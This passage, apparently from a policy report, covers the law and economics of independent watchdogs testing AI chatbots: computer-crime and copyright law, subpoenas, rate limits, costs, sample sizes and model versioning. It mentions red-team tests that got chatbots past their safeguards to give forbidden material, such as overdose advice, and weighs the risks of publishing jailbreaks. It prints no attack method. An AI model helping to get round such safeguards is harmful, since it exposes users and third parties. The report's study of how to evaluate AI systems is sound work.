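| Bypassing technical protection | The company, or prosecutors if the tester did it wilfully for profit | The tester got round a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work |
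| Subpoena | Either side in a lawsuit, even one that doesn't involve the watchdog | The watchdog holds relevant records |
| Government investigation | A federal agency or state attorney general | The inquiry is within its powers and the information is reasonably relevant |

A watchdog that tests carefully and reports accurately has a strong defense against most accusations of breaking the law. Subpoenas and investigations are harder to resist because neither requires accusing the watchdog of anything.

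### Contract and defamation claims

AI developers may have preferred closing accounts to suing under their terms because a loss would be hard to prove. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and it is hard to say what OpenAI loses when someone pays for a few hundred prompts and publishes an unflattering result. The company might lose customers over the finding, but American courts are reluctant to compensate a company for damage to its reputation unless its claim meets the stricter rules for defamation.

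In the 1990s, reporters for the broadcaster ABC used false names and work histories to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion, then filmed how staff handled food. Food Lion sued, and a jury awarded it more than $5 million. In 1999 an appeals court cut the award to $2, for trespass and disloyalty to an employer, and refused to add damages for harm caused by the broadcast. This should reassure a watchdog that has to register under an invented identity, although ABC could afford years of litigation. Social media researchers have also faced contract claims, most prominently in X Corp.'s suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

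A large AI company would probably count as a public figure in a defamation case, so an honest mistake by a watchdog wouldn't be enough for the company to win. Courts also protect opinions. NewsGuard, an American company, scores news outlets for reliability and also tests chatbots. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the left-leaning site Consortium News sued over a low rating, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion.

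This defence suits a ranking or a verdict such as "unsafe" better than a measurement. A claim that a chatbot gave way in 62% of attempts is a statement of fact, and a watchdog would need its transcripts, dates and grading records to defend it. Showing the company the findings before publication, as NewsGuard does with the sites it rates, also helps, because a watchdog that has considered the company's corrections is harder to portray as reckless.

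### Computer-crime law after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. For years, prosecutors and companies argued that people exceeded their authorised access when they used a computer for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal crime.

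The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but his department's policy limited its use to police work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he hadn't broken the Act. It held that the Act covers people who enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to reach.

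The gate is up for someone testing ChatGPT through an ordinary account. The McGill team asked for forbidden material, but through a text box that OpenAI had opened to customers. In a footnote, however, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether contracts and policies can too. A company could argue that a ban on automated access limits entry, whereas a ban on asking for overdose advice only limits use. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a similar dispute decided the year before, a federal district court sided with academics who wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. The judge held that breaching the sites' terms would not by itself be a crime.

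The risk rises sharply once a company has told the tester to stop. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Power Ventures, a start-up, had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation because it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. A watchdog that loses its account and opens another under a different name is therefore in a much weaker position than one still using its first account. Accessing another customer's data would also be hard to defend.

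In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Under the same policy, breaking terms of service is not enough on its own to justify charges. One of the policy's examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is very close to what the academics in *Sandvig* had planned.

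The instruction about terms of service may help AI watchdogs more than the one about research, since it isn't limited to security. But the policy only instructs federal prosecutors, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It doesn't stop a company from suing under the same Act, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws.

### Where security research stops

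A tester who gets a chatbot to give overdose instructions has arguably found a vulnerability, because they defeated a safeguard. It is harder to call it a vulnerability when a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration deadline to anyone who asks, or writes warmer job references for men than for women, since no attacker is involved and nothing has broken. These are failures of accuracy or fairness, and a legal protection written for security flaws may not cover them.

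Tests of this kind are also the least likely to need protection, because the tester only has to ask the model questions. The gap matters most for a test that does both, such as one that bypasses a model's safeguards to check for stereotypes that don't appear in its usual answers. A prosecutor could accept that the tester meant well and still doubt that the test counted as security research.

### The 2024 copyright decision

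Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but only if the researcher lawfully acquired the device that runs the software or has permission from the computer's owner. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so an outside tester would need permission from OpenAI or its hosting company.

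In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption that would let them bypass such measures to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that they filed a supporting comment, and that Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer-crime section endorsed the idea.

The Librarian refused the exemption. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the researchers had not shown that Section 1201 was hindering it. Most of the obstacles they described, such as account bans and restrictive terms, came from the companies' control over their own online services, so a copyright exemption would not remove them. The Office also doubted that some common methods, including jailbreaking a model with cleverly worded prompts, legally counted as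 bypassing a technical measure.

The Office's view may help a watchdog that only types prompts, because it doesn't need an exemption from a ban that doesn't apply to it. But that view doesn't bind a judge in a later lawsuit, whereas an exemption would have. Klyman and colleagues warned before the decision that an exemption wouldn't be enough, because researchers could still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

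### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act as passed has no defence for good-faith research. English defamation law is also harder on publishers than American law, because the defendant must prove that a statement is true. However, a business that sues must show serious financial loss, and a defendant can argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest.

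A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of unauthorised access that involve breaching a security measure. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service shouldn't by itself lead to criminal liability, which is clearer than anything in *Van Buren*. In 2025 Portugal added an exemption for good-faith security research, with the same drawback for anyone who studies bias. Another directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026, lets courts quickly dismiss manifestly unfounded civil claims against people who speak on public matters, and order the claimant to pay the costs. It covers cases with a cross-border element, which many disputes between a European watchdog and an American AI company would have.

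### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In August 2025, as part of a lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI began demanding documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was challenging OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business. In April, OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of a "relentless" campaign, including press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets (OpenAI, 2025).

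A party to an American lawsuit can send a subpoena to an outsider without first asking the judge. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* summarises press reports that at least seven nonprofits received one from OpenAI. In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh, which had filed a supporting brief, denied any contact with Musk.

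Most of the subpoena recipients whose stories became public were campaigners rather than model testers. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, which works on AI safety policy, received one subpoena and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another addressed to him personally. Calvin accused OpenAI of legal intimidation. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' conduct, received a nearly identical demand.

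The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin, and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied receiving money from Musk.

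OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a rival was paying for the campaign against it, particularly when a group had taken a side in court. That concern applies less to the groups that hadn't, and it doesn't explain why the demand to the Midas Project covered all communications with journalists, among others. A short question about Musk's money would have cost much less to answer.

At the end of August, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any role Meta had in it, but left open the possibility of allowing them later (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Lawyers told Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, that the requests were unreasonable and that he didn't have to produce everything, but he had to find a lawyer first.

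A model-testing watchdog could easily end up in the same position. If a family sued an AI company over a suicide, either side might want the records of anyone who had tested how the company's chatbot responds to people in distress.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard's dispute is with the American government. Its analysts score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria, and advertisers use the scores to avoid unreliable sites. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. In 31 parts covering the whole period since NewsGuard's founding in 2018, the FTC demanded material including financial reports, the names of customers and, according to NewsGuard, reporters' notes.

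NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, alleging that the agency had retaliated against it for speech that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, considered biased against conservatives. The complaint quotes a 2025 interview in which Ferguson said that the agency's tools "are expensive when applied to you even if we don't win". NewsGuard argued that it had less than 0.1% of the market for advertising tools like its own, too little to be a credible target for a competition inquiry.

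NewsGuard also objected to a condition the FTC had put on a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition bars the merged company from directing advertising according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", among other things, and NewsGuard said this amounted to a blacklist. The FTC had widened the condition after Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, complained that the first version would let Omnicom keep using NewsGuard. One long-standing NewsGuard client then declined to renew its contract, citing "recent developments".

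Ferguson set out the FTC's case in March 2026, in the *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that it was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers, and that NewsGuard's was one of 17 demands still outstanding. He argued that NewsGuard's demand was not unusual, since another recipient's had 29 parts. He described his earlier remarks about NewsGuard as ordinary statements of enforcement priorities, and said that the merger condition applied to every service of NewsGuard's type. He also said NewsGuard hadn't shown that it had changed anything it published.

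NewsGuard and Ferguson disagree about a letter that FTC staff sent in January 2026. NewsGuard says the staff merely repeated their most intrusive demands. Ferguson says they narrowed the request to five of the 31 parts and treated the rest as satisfied, and he quotes NewsGuard's lawyers acknowledging this. The five parts still included the identity of business customers, one of NewsGuard's main worries. Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* notes that in March, outside this case, a judge called the agency's boycott subpoenas "exceedingly broad".

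The FTC dropped the demand on 16 April 2026. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the agency said it no longer needed the records because three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had agreed to similar restrictions. NewsGuard replied that these agreements made its situation worse by giving more of the advertising industry a reason to avoid it. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to temporarily halt the FTC's actions, finding that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and in October 2026 the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

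Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, did better against a demand that the FTC issued on the same day. A judge blocked the demand in August 2025 as a probable violation of free speech, and an appeals court refused to lift the block that October. The courts in these cases have not settled whether a recipient can challenge a demand in court before the agency tries to enforce it. In May 2026 Media Matters argued that a new Supreme Court decision in favour of an anti-abortion pregnancy centre supported its right to do so (Dreid 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). A small watchdog that had to wait would spend months not knowing whether it must hand over its files.

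### The cost of defending a weak claim

By the time the FTC withdrew its demand, NewsGuard had handed over 41,183 pages and its lawyers had met agency staff at least ten times. NewsGuard said its legal costs were close to 30% of its revenue from the advertising service under investigation. Ferguson replied that every recipient of such a demand has legal expenses. He may be right about the law, but the expense is harder for a small organisation to bear, because it depends far more on how much the agency asks for than on how much the recipient earns.

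James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the nonprofits would face equally large legal bills whether they answered OpenAI's subpoenas or fought them, and that answering would also require extensive searches. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, even when they win. Many states have laws that let a defendant get a weak claim about speech dismissed early and recover legal fees, but these laws generally don't help someone subpoenaed in another person's lawsuit. A federal judge can make the party that sent a subpoena pay some of the recipient's costs, but the recipient usually needs a lawyer to ask for this.

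Legal fees are out of proportion to the budget of a project like SpeechMap. Its developer changed judging models to save about $9 on each model tested, while an American lawyer commonly charges several hundred dollars an hour. A lawsuit could also reveal the name behind the developer's alias, and the developer could be personally liable if the project has no company or charity behind it. Because SpeechMap has already published its data, it would have less to search for and hand over. A university team such as McGill's can call on the university's lawyers, but those lawyers represent the university, which may prefer to end a dispute quietly.

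Insurance can cover legal fees, but an insurer will want to know about existing disputes before selling a policy. Particle News mentions insurance denials among the consequences that the nonprofits reported after OpenAI's subpoenas. A watchdog that waits until its first legal threat to seek insurance may therefore be unable to buy it.

A legal dispute reduces monitoring most directly by taking up staff time. In a team of three, the person who keeps track of the transcripts probably also runs the tests. If that person spends a month searching old emails, the watchdog may miss a model release, and it can't later test the model as it was that month.

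### What a statutory safe harbor would need to cover

A law could protect testers from prosecutors and from every company at once, which no company's promise can do. Klyman and colleagues also argue that companies will promise little more voluntarily, since several said they wouldn't change their policies until the government required it.

Klyman and colleagues proposed building on the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would have given researchers access to social media data. One section would have protected people who collect platform data for journalism or research from civil claims and criminal charges, if they protected users' privacy and didn't overburden the platform. Klyman and colleagues thought the section's wording probably left out services such as OpenAI's API, and asked Congress to include them. Congress didn't pass the bill that session.

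The idea has since gained wider support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended safe harbors for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favors narrower safe harbors that protect only people who follow established good practice.

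To be useful to a watchdog, such a law would have to protect testers from every claim they might face over the same act, because a company that loses one claim can bring another. Those claims can arise under contracts, federal and state computer-crime laws, and the ban on bypassing technical protection. The law would also have to specify who qualifies and define research broadly enough to include work on bias, inaccuracy and harmful advice. Klyman and colleagues observe that laboratories with direct connections to the companies already do much of the published research, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. A law that protected only universities or accredited auditors would leave SpeechMap's developer unprotected.

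Immunity from liability would not have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas or the FTC's demand, since neither depended on showing that the recipient had tested anything unlawfully. Watchdogs would need a different kind of protection against such demands, such as a law that could make the sender pay for the recipient's search or require the sender to show that it can't get the information elsewhere. These rules would help against a hostile government only if courts applied them before the cost of responding had harmed the watchdog.

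The main objection to a safe harbor is that it could shield bad actors. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research, and an honest researcher could publish a method that criminals then copy. Klyman and colleagues answer that testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and the safe harbor would protect only people who follow strict rules of good faith. The claim about adversaries goes too far. A hostile intelligence agency may well find a jailbreak without help, but publishing a working one before the company has fixed it makes misuse easier for a teenager with a grudge, who may not find one alone.

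The second half is more persuasive, at least for immunity from lawsuits. A company could still filter dangerous requests, and using the answers to hurt somebody would still be a crime. A safe harbor could also require anyone claiming protection to show evidence of a real study, such as a written plan, secure storage and a delay before publishing anything dangerous. Few attackers would have this, and the threat of a contract claim from OpenAI deters few of them now. Brundage and colleagues add that a safe harbor should avoid creating a "liability gap", so a researcher who carelessly harmed a third party should presumably still have to pay.

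The objection is stronger against a right to keep an account, because a company that has to restore access while somebody decides whether the user is genuine may be serving an attacker. Legislators could limit that right to researchers already vetted by an outside body, and give immunity from lawsuits to anyone who can prove good faith afterwards. An unaffiliated tester would then be safe from a ruinous claim, but could still lose the account.

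## How much testing do rate limits and costs allow?

Even a watchdog in good standing with every company can send only a limited number of prompts. API providers set rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time, and many also cap monthly spending. Consumer apps have message caps and software to detect automated users. OpenAI says its API limits are meant to stop abuse, share capacity fairly and protect its servers from surges in traffic. A large test can look like such a surge, even though the limits aren't aimed at watchdogs.

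### Limits on API accounts

Providers limit how many requests and tokens an account can use per minute. A program that exceeds either limit gets an error and has to wait. At OpenAI, failed requests also count towards the limit, so a badly written script can keep itself blocked by retrying.

The limits depend on the account's tier. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list the following standard limits for the Claude Fable 5 series and for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

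| Company and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input and 100,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic, Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 input and 300,000 output | $1,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 input and 800,000 output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | Set for each customer |
| OpenAI, Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | Set for each customer |
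| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | Set for each customer |

OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they buy more credit. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and no deposit or purchase will move an account up. Customers can ask for higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. New accounts may start in an Evaluation tier, which has unpublished limits lower than those in the table. Anthropic's system could be awkward for a watchdog that tests heavily for one week each quarter and hardly uses its account in between.

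### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 4% of a watchdog's test conversations, and the watchdog wants to know whether the rate has risen to 6% a few months later. It first has to decide how often it can tolerate being wrong. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of noticing a rise of the chosen size if it has really happened, and 80% is the usual choice. The number of conversations needed in each period, n, is then roughly:

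n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.04 and 0.06. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for 5% significance (allowing for a change in either direction) and 80% power. The first part of the formula is about 7.85, the part in square brackets is 0.0948 and the last part is 0.0004, so n is about 1,860. n is large because the formula divides by the square of the small difference between the two rates.

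If the watchdog wants an answer for each of four languages, it needs 7,440 conversations. At ten turns each, that makes 74,400 requests per model in each period. At 50 requests a minute, the run takes about 25 hours. That rate was the entry-level limit for Claude as recently as April 2026, according to Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools. At the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic's Start tier now allows, the requests alone would take 19 minutes. But in an app that capped each user at 100 messages a day, one account would need 744 days. Real caps vary by product and subscription, but the company would probably have replaced the model before a two-year test finished.

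Even 1,860 conversations may be too few. A watchdog that tests five models in four languages makes 20 comparisons, and at 5% significance it should expect about one false alarm per round if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% among the 20 comparisons would fix this but require about 3,540 conversations per comparison. Rerunning only the comparisons that raise an alarm would take fewer conversations. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. Repeating ten prompts 186 times each would measure those ten prompts precisely, but the result might not hold for other prompts.

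### What the run costs

Each turn of a chatbot conversation is usually more expensive than the last. The model needs the earlier text to answer a new message, so the program normally resends that text every turn, and the watchdog pays for it again as input. If each user message is 100 tokens long and each reply is 300, the first request contains 100 input tokens and the tenth contains 3,700. The ten-turn conversation uses 19,000 input tokens, although the user wrote only 1,000, plus 3,000 output tokens. Running 7,440 such conversations uses about 141 million input tokens and 22 million output tokens.

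The table below shows the cost of this run for five models. The rates come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and xAI. The rate for Google's model comes from Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) and applies from 1 December.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of one period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $2,024 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2,024 |
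| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $1,012 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $506 |
| Grok 4.6 | $2 / $6 | $417 |

All five together cost about $6,000 per period, so a single before-and-after comparison costs about $12,000. A watchdog that keeps testing can use each round as the baseline for the next, so quarterly monitoring costs about $24,000 a year.

These figures are probably too low, because many models write out reasoning before they answer and providers charge for those tokens. Adding 300 tokens of reasoning per reply would raise the cost of the GPT-6.2 Astra run by about $890. Costs will also differ among the four languages. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who use languages with little training data pay more per unit of useful output, and that exchange rate changes add to the problem because providers charge in US dollars.

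Grading can be very cheap. If an AI judge reads each 4,000-token transcript with 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes a 200-token verdict, grading all 37,200 conversations would cost about $22 with Claude Haiku 5.5 ($0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens) and about $1,790 with Claude Fable 5.2. A watchdog should also have people check some of the grades. Checking 2% of the transcripts at five minutes each would take 62 hours and require reviewers who together know four languages. This would probably cost far more than grading with Haiku.

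Two discounts can reduce the bill. One is caching, in which the provider stores the earlier part of a conversation and charges less to read it again. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache instead of $8, though storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input. If all the resent text qualified, the cost of the Fable run would fall from $2,024 to about $1,190. Some might not, because providers have usually required a minimum length for caching.

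The other discount is for batches, which the provider processes when it has spare capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for them, but xAI gives no batch discount on many of its models. Batches work well for single questions but badly for conversations, because the watchdog can't send the second message until it has the first reply. A ten-turn run therefore needs ten batches in sequence. xAI completes most batches within 24 hours, so the run could take ten days. OpenAI's lowest paid tier also lets a customer queue only 3 million input tokens at a time for GPT-6 Astra, but the tenth turn of this run alone contains about 27.5 million.

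Spending caps may be the tightest limit for a new watchdog. Anthropic's token limits would let a Start-tier account finish the Fable run in about five hours. But the run costs four times the tier's monthly cap, so without caching it would spread over five calendar months unless Anthropic raised the cap. By then the company might have changed the model without saying so. Google's initial cap for paying customers is $250, and it may also limit them to $10 of spending every ten minutes. They can move to a $2,000 cap, enough for the Gemini run, once they have paid $100 and three days have passed since their first payment.

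### Bot detection and the health chatbot study

Companies try to stop software from operating their apps. They use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), filter suspicious traffic, and recognise returning devices from browser and hardware details (device fingerprinting). Small tests are still possible, since the McGill team completed 60 conversations per system with browser automation, but a run of 7,440 would be much harder to get past the filters.

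*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attempt to test consumer health chatbots ran into this problem and several others. The team, which included researchers from MIT and Johns Hopkins University, wanted to know whether chatbots give different health answers to different people, and especially whether they tend to go along with what the user already believes, which is known as sycophancy. The researchers created simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, stated beliefs and social circumstances that affect health. They then turned established questionnaires, including the Vaccination Attitudes Examination scale and scales of attitudes to reproduction, into multi-turn conversations.

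The first barrier was writing the questions. Plain factual questions got stable answers, perhaps because chatbots use standard safety wording for common medical topics. Those stable answers hid sycophancy that appeared only as a conversation went on. Questionnaires that measure people's attitudes are also not designed to make a model behave differently. The team suggests longer scenarios, such as a patient who keeps playing down chest pain, to test whether the chatbot eventually challenges the patient or starts to reassure them.

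Second, the team couldn't tell which details about a user affected the answers. The apps didn't disclose whether they used location, cookies, earlier conversations, device type or subscription level, and the testers couldn't always reset a session to a clean state. When two accounts got different answers to the same question, the cause could have been personalisation, a safety filter or chance.

The third barrier was technical. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large tests in the browser. The API was easier to use, but it might not show the behaviour the team wanted to study.

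Fourth, it was hard to decide which differences mattered. An answer can be factually correct and still reassure someone who should see a doctor. Human reviewers can notice this, but their judgments are hard to standardise, and an AI judge may have learned to prefer agreeable answers. Finally, the chatbots changed without traceable version numbers, so nobody could reliably repeat the test.

Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable independent framework exists for examining how health chatbots behave in ordinary use. They base this more on experience than on measurement. They don't name the chatbots or report how many sessions the companies blocked, so readers can't judge how much each barrier mattered or whether a bigger team could have got further. The McGill audit is a partial counterexample because it produced results from consumer apps. But its task was simpler, since a tester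 can see whether a chatbot wrote something harmful without knowing what information the app had about the user.

The team wants companies to let approved researchers test at scale under the conditions that ordinary users experience, with privacy safeguards and a log of the researchers' activity. It also wants companies to disclose which kinds of user information can affect health answers. They could do this without revealing how their systems work.

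### Why API results may not describe the app

A request to an API normally contains only what the tester puts in it. An app may add hidden instructions, memories of earlier conversations, the user's approximate location and web search results. It may also route each message to a different model or pass the answer through extra filters. These differences can make the app safer or less safe than the API. For example, a filter may block an answer about overdoses, while a memory that the user distrusts doctors may make the chatbot more likely to agree with the user.

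Watchdogs can copy some of this. OpenAI's price list includes a model called "chat-latest" under the heading ChatGPT. It costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so the example run would cost about $1,380. A similar earlier model, ChatGPT-4o, pointed to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT. Testers can also write their own system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the conversation) and switch on web search. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, so one search per turn would add $744 per model, plus the cost of the retrieved text. But testers can't copy a filter or routing rule that the company hasn't described.

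A practical compromise is to run the large sample through the API and a small one in the app. Sixty ten-turn conversations in the app would take six days at 100 messages a day. That sample would be enough to detect a gap as large as the 24 points McGill found between ChatGPT's API and its app, but not a gap of two points. A watchdog could also recruit people, as States United did. A hundred volunteers with their own accounts could send 74,400 messages in about eight days at the same cap. Their accounts would have different histories and locations, which would make the sample more realistic but the cause of any difference harder to find.

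### Free credits and research access

Some companies give researchers free or subsidised API use. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed outside researchers and reviewed the arrangements at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They found that the cost of robust research excluded some people and that subsidies at some companies helped. But the companies chose who got access, so they could favour research that matched their own priorities or was less threatening commercially, and their selection processes were not always transparent or well staffed.

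In 2024, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in credits, which expired after 12 months, and the company reviewed applications every three months. A $1,000 grant would pay for about half of one GPT-6.2 Astra run in the example. It would suit a single study better than continuous monitoring, which would need a new application each year. The three-month review cycle would also be too slow for a watchdog that wanted to apply for credits and test a model in the first week after its release.

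Eligibility rules can also exclude watchdogs. Anthropic's credits are for safety research, and a company might not count a study of voting information as that. Cloud providers' academic programmes are of little use to a volunteer like SpeechMap's developer. Many watchdogs both research and campaign, and Harrington and Vermeulen point out that EU law may leave out people at such groups because it defines researchers by their affiliation with a research organisation, such as a university.

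Ordinary customers can get credits too. Anthropic includes monthly API credits with some subscriptions, up to $500 for a Team plan. It also moves Team customers to at least its Build tier if they link their API account. A watchdog wouldn't have to describe its research to qualify, but it would have to keep paying for the subscription. Google may use prompts and responses from its free tier, but not its paid tiers, to improve its products, so a paid tier is the better choice for a watchdog that wants to keep its test questions private.

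Before accepting credits, a watchdog should check when they expire, how likely they are to be renewed, whether location or use is restricted, and whether it must show the company its results before publishing. Adan and colleagues count credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. They count charitable grants as fully under the evaluator's control for the funded period. Credits may also affect a watchdog's independence from the company it tests.

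### Cheaper ways to run the test

The simplest way to reduce the number of test conversations is to look only for larger changes. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 550 conversations in each period, compared with 1,860 for a rise from 4% to 6%. But a test with 550 conversations per period would miss the smaller rise about two times in three. A watchdog that finds no change should therefore publish the smallest change it could reliably have detected, rather than report that the model hasn't got worse.

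Spreading 1,860 conversations across all four languages, instead of using 1,860 for each, cuts the cost by three-quarters. This works if the model gets worse in every language. But if the failure rate rises from 4% to 6% in only one language, the overall rate rises to just 4.5%, and the test would catch the change about one time in nine.

Cutting conversations from ten turns to five reduces the cost of the GPT-6.2 Astra run by more than half, from $2,024 to about $710, because the watchdog resends less text. Five turns use 4,500 input tokens, less than a quarter of what ten turns use. But the watchdog will miss failures that appear late in a conversation, which is where Gorijavolu and colleagues expect to find sycophancy.

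Sequential testing means checking the results at planned points and stopping early if the evidence is already strong. It saves a lot of testing when a model has become much worse, since a jump from 4% to 15% would be obvious within a few hundred conversations. The watchdog has to use a stricter threshold at the early checks, because applying the usual 5% test at each of five checks gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm. The full test then needs a somewhat larger sample, and the watchdog can't know beforehand what the test will cost. Results that stop a test early tend to exaggerate the size of the change, so a watchdog that wants an accurate figure for publication may have to continue testing.

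Watchdogs can also pool their data. OpenAI's rules stop them from sharing accounts, but each could test one language or one model and publish the answers for the others to use. A watchdog that needs a baseline from last spring may find it in SpeechMap's public collection, even if the company has since withdrawn the model and it can no longer be tested. Pooling works only if the groups agree in advance on the same prompts, settings and grading, which leaves them less free to follow their own interests. Groups that rely on the same questions will also miss the same problems.

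## How can a watchdog know which model it tested?

A watchdog sends its prompts to a name, such as GPT-4o, and the company decides which model runs under that name on a given day. Outsiders usually can't tell which model and settings produced an answer, or whether either has changed since the last test. Because of this version opacity, a watchdog that compares this spring's answers with last spring's usually has to assume that it tested the same model both times.

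Ordinary software rarely has this problem, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). A public warning about a security flaw lists the affected versions of a program, and anyone can identify a program file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. An API customer never receives the model file, so they can't compute its hash.

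Some findings hold even if the model behind a name later changes. If ChatGPT gave a tester overdose instructions on 3 May, that remains true whatever OpenAI does afterwards. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept closed models as good enough for showing that something can happen. They are much more doubtful about failure rates and about comparisons between models or dates, because these assume that past answers are evidence about whatever now has the same name. Monitoring projects mostly publish rates and trends, so these doubts apply to most of their results.

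### What can change behind a fixed name

A company can train a model further, which changes its weights, and offer the result under the old name. It can also change other parts of the system that customers use, such as the system prompt. Three times in 2025, people using xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues.

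A company can also add or loosen a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. If a watchdog tests self-harm advice, a new filter could cut the failure rate to almost zero without any change to the model. Users of that product would be safer, but the watchdog would learn little about another product that uses the same model without the filter.

A company may also route easy questions to a smaller model, or some of its users to a version it is trying out. It can change the sampling settings too, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token.

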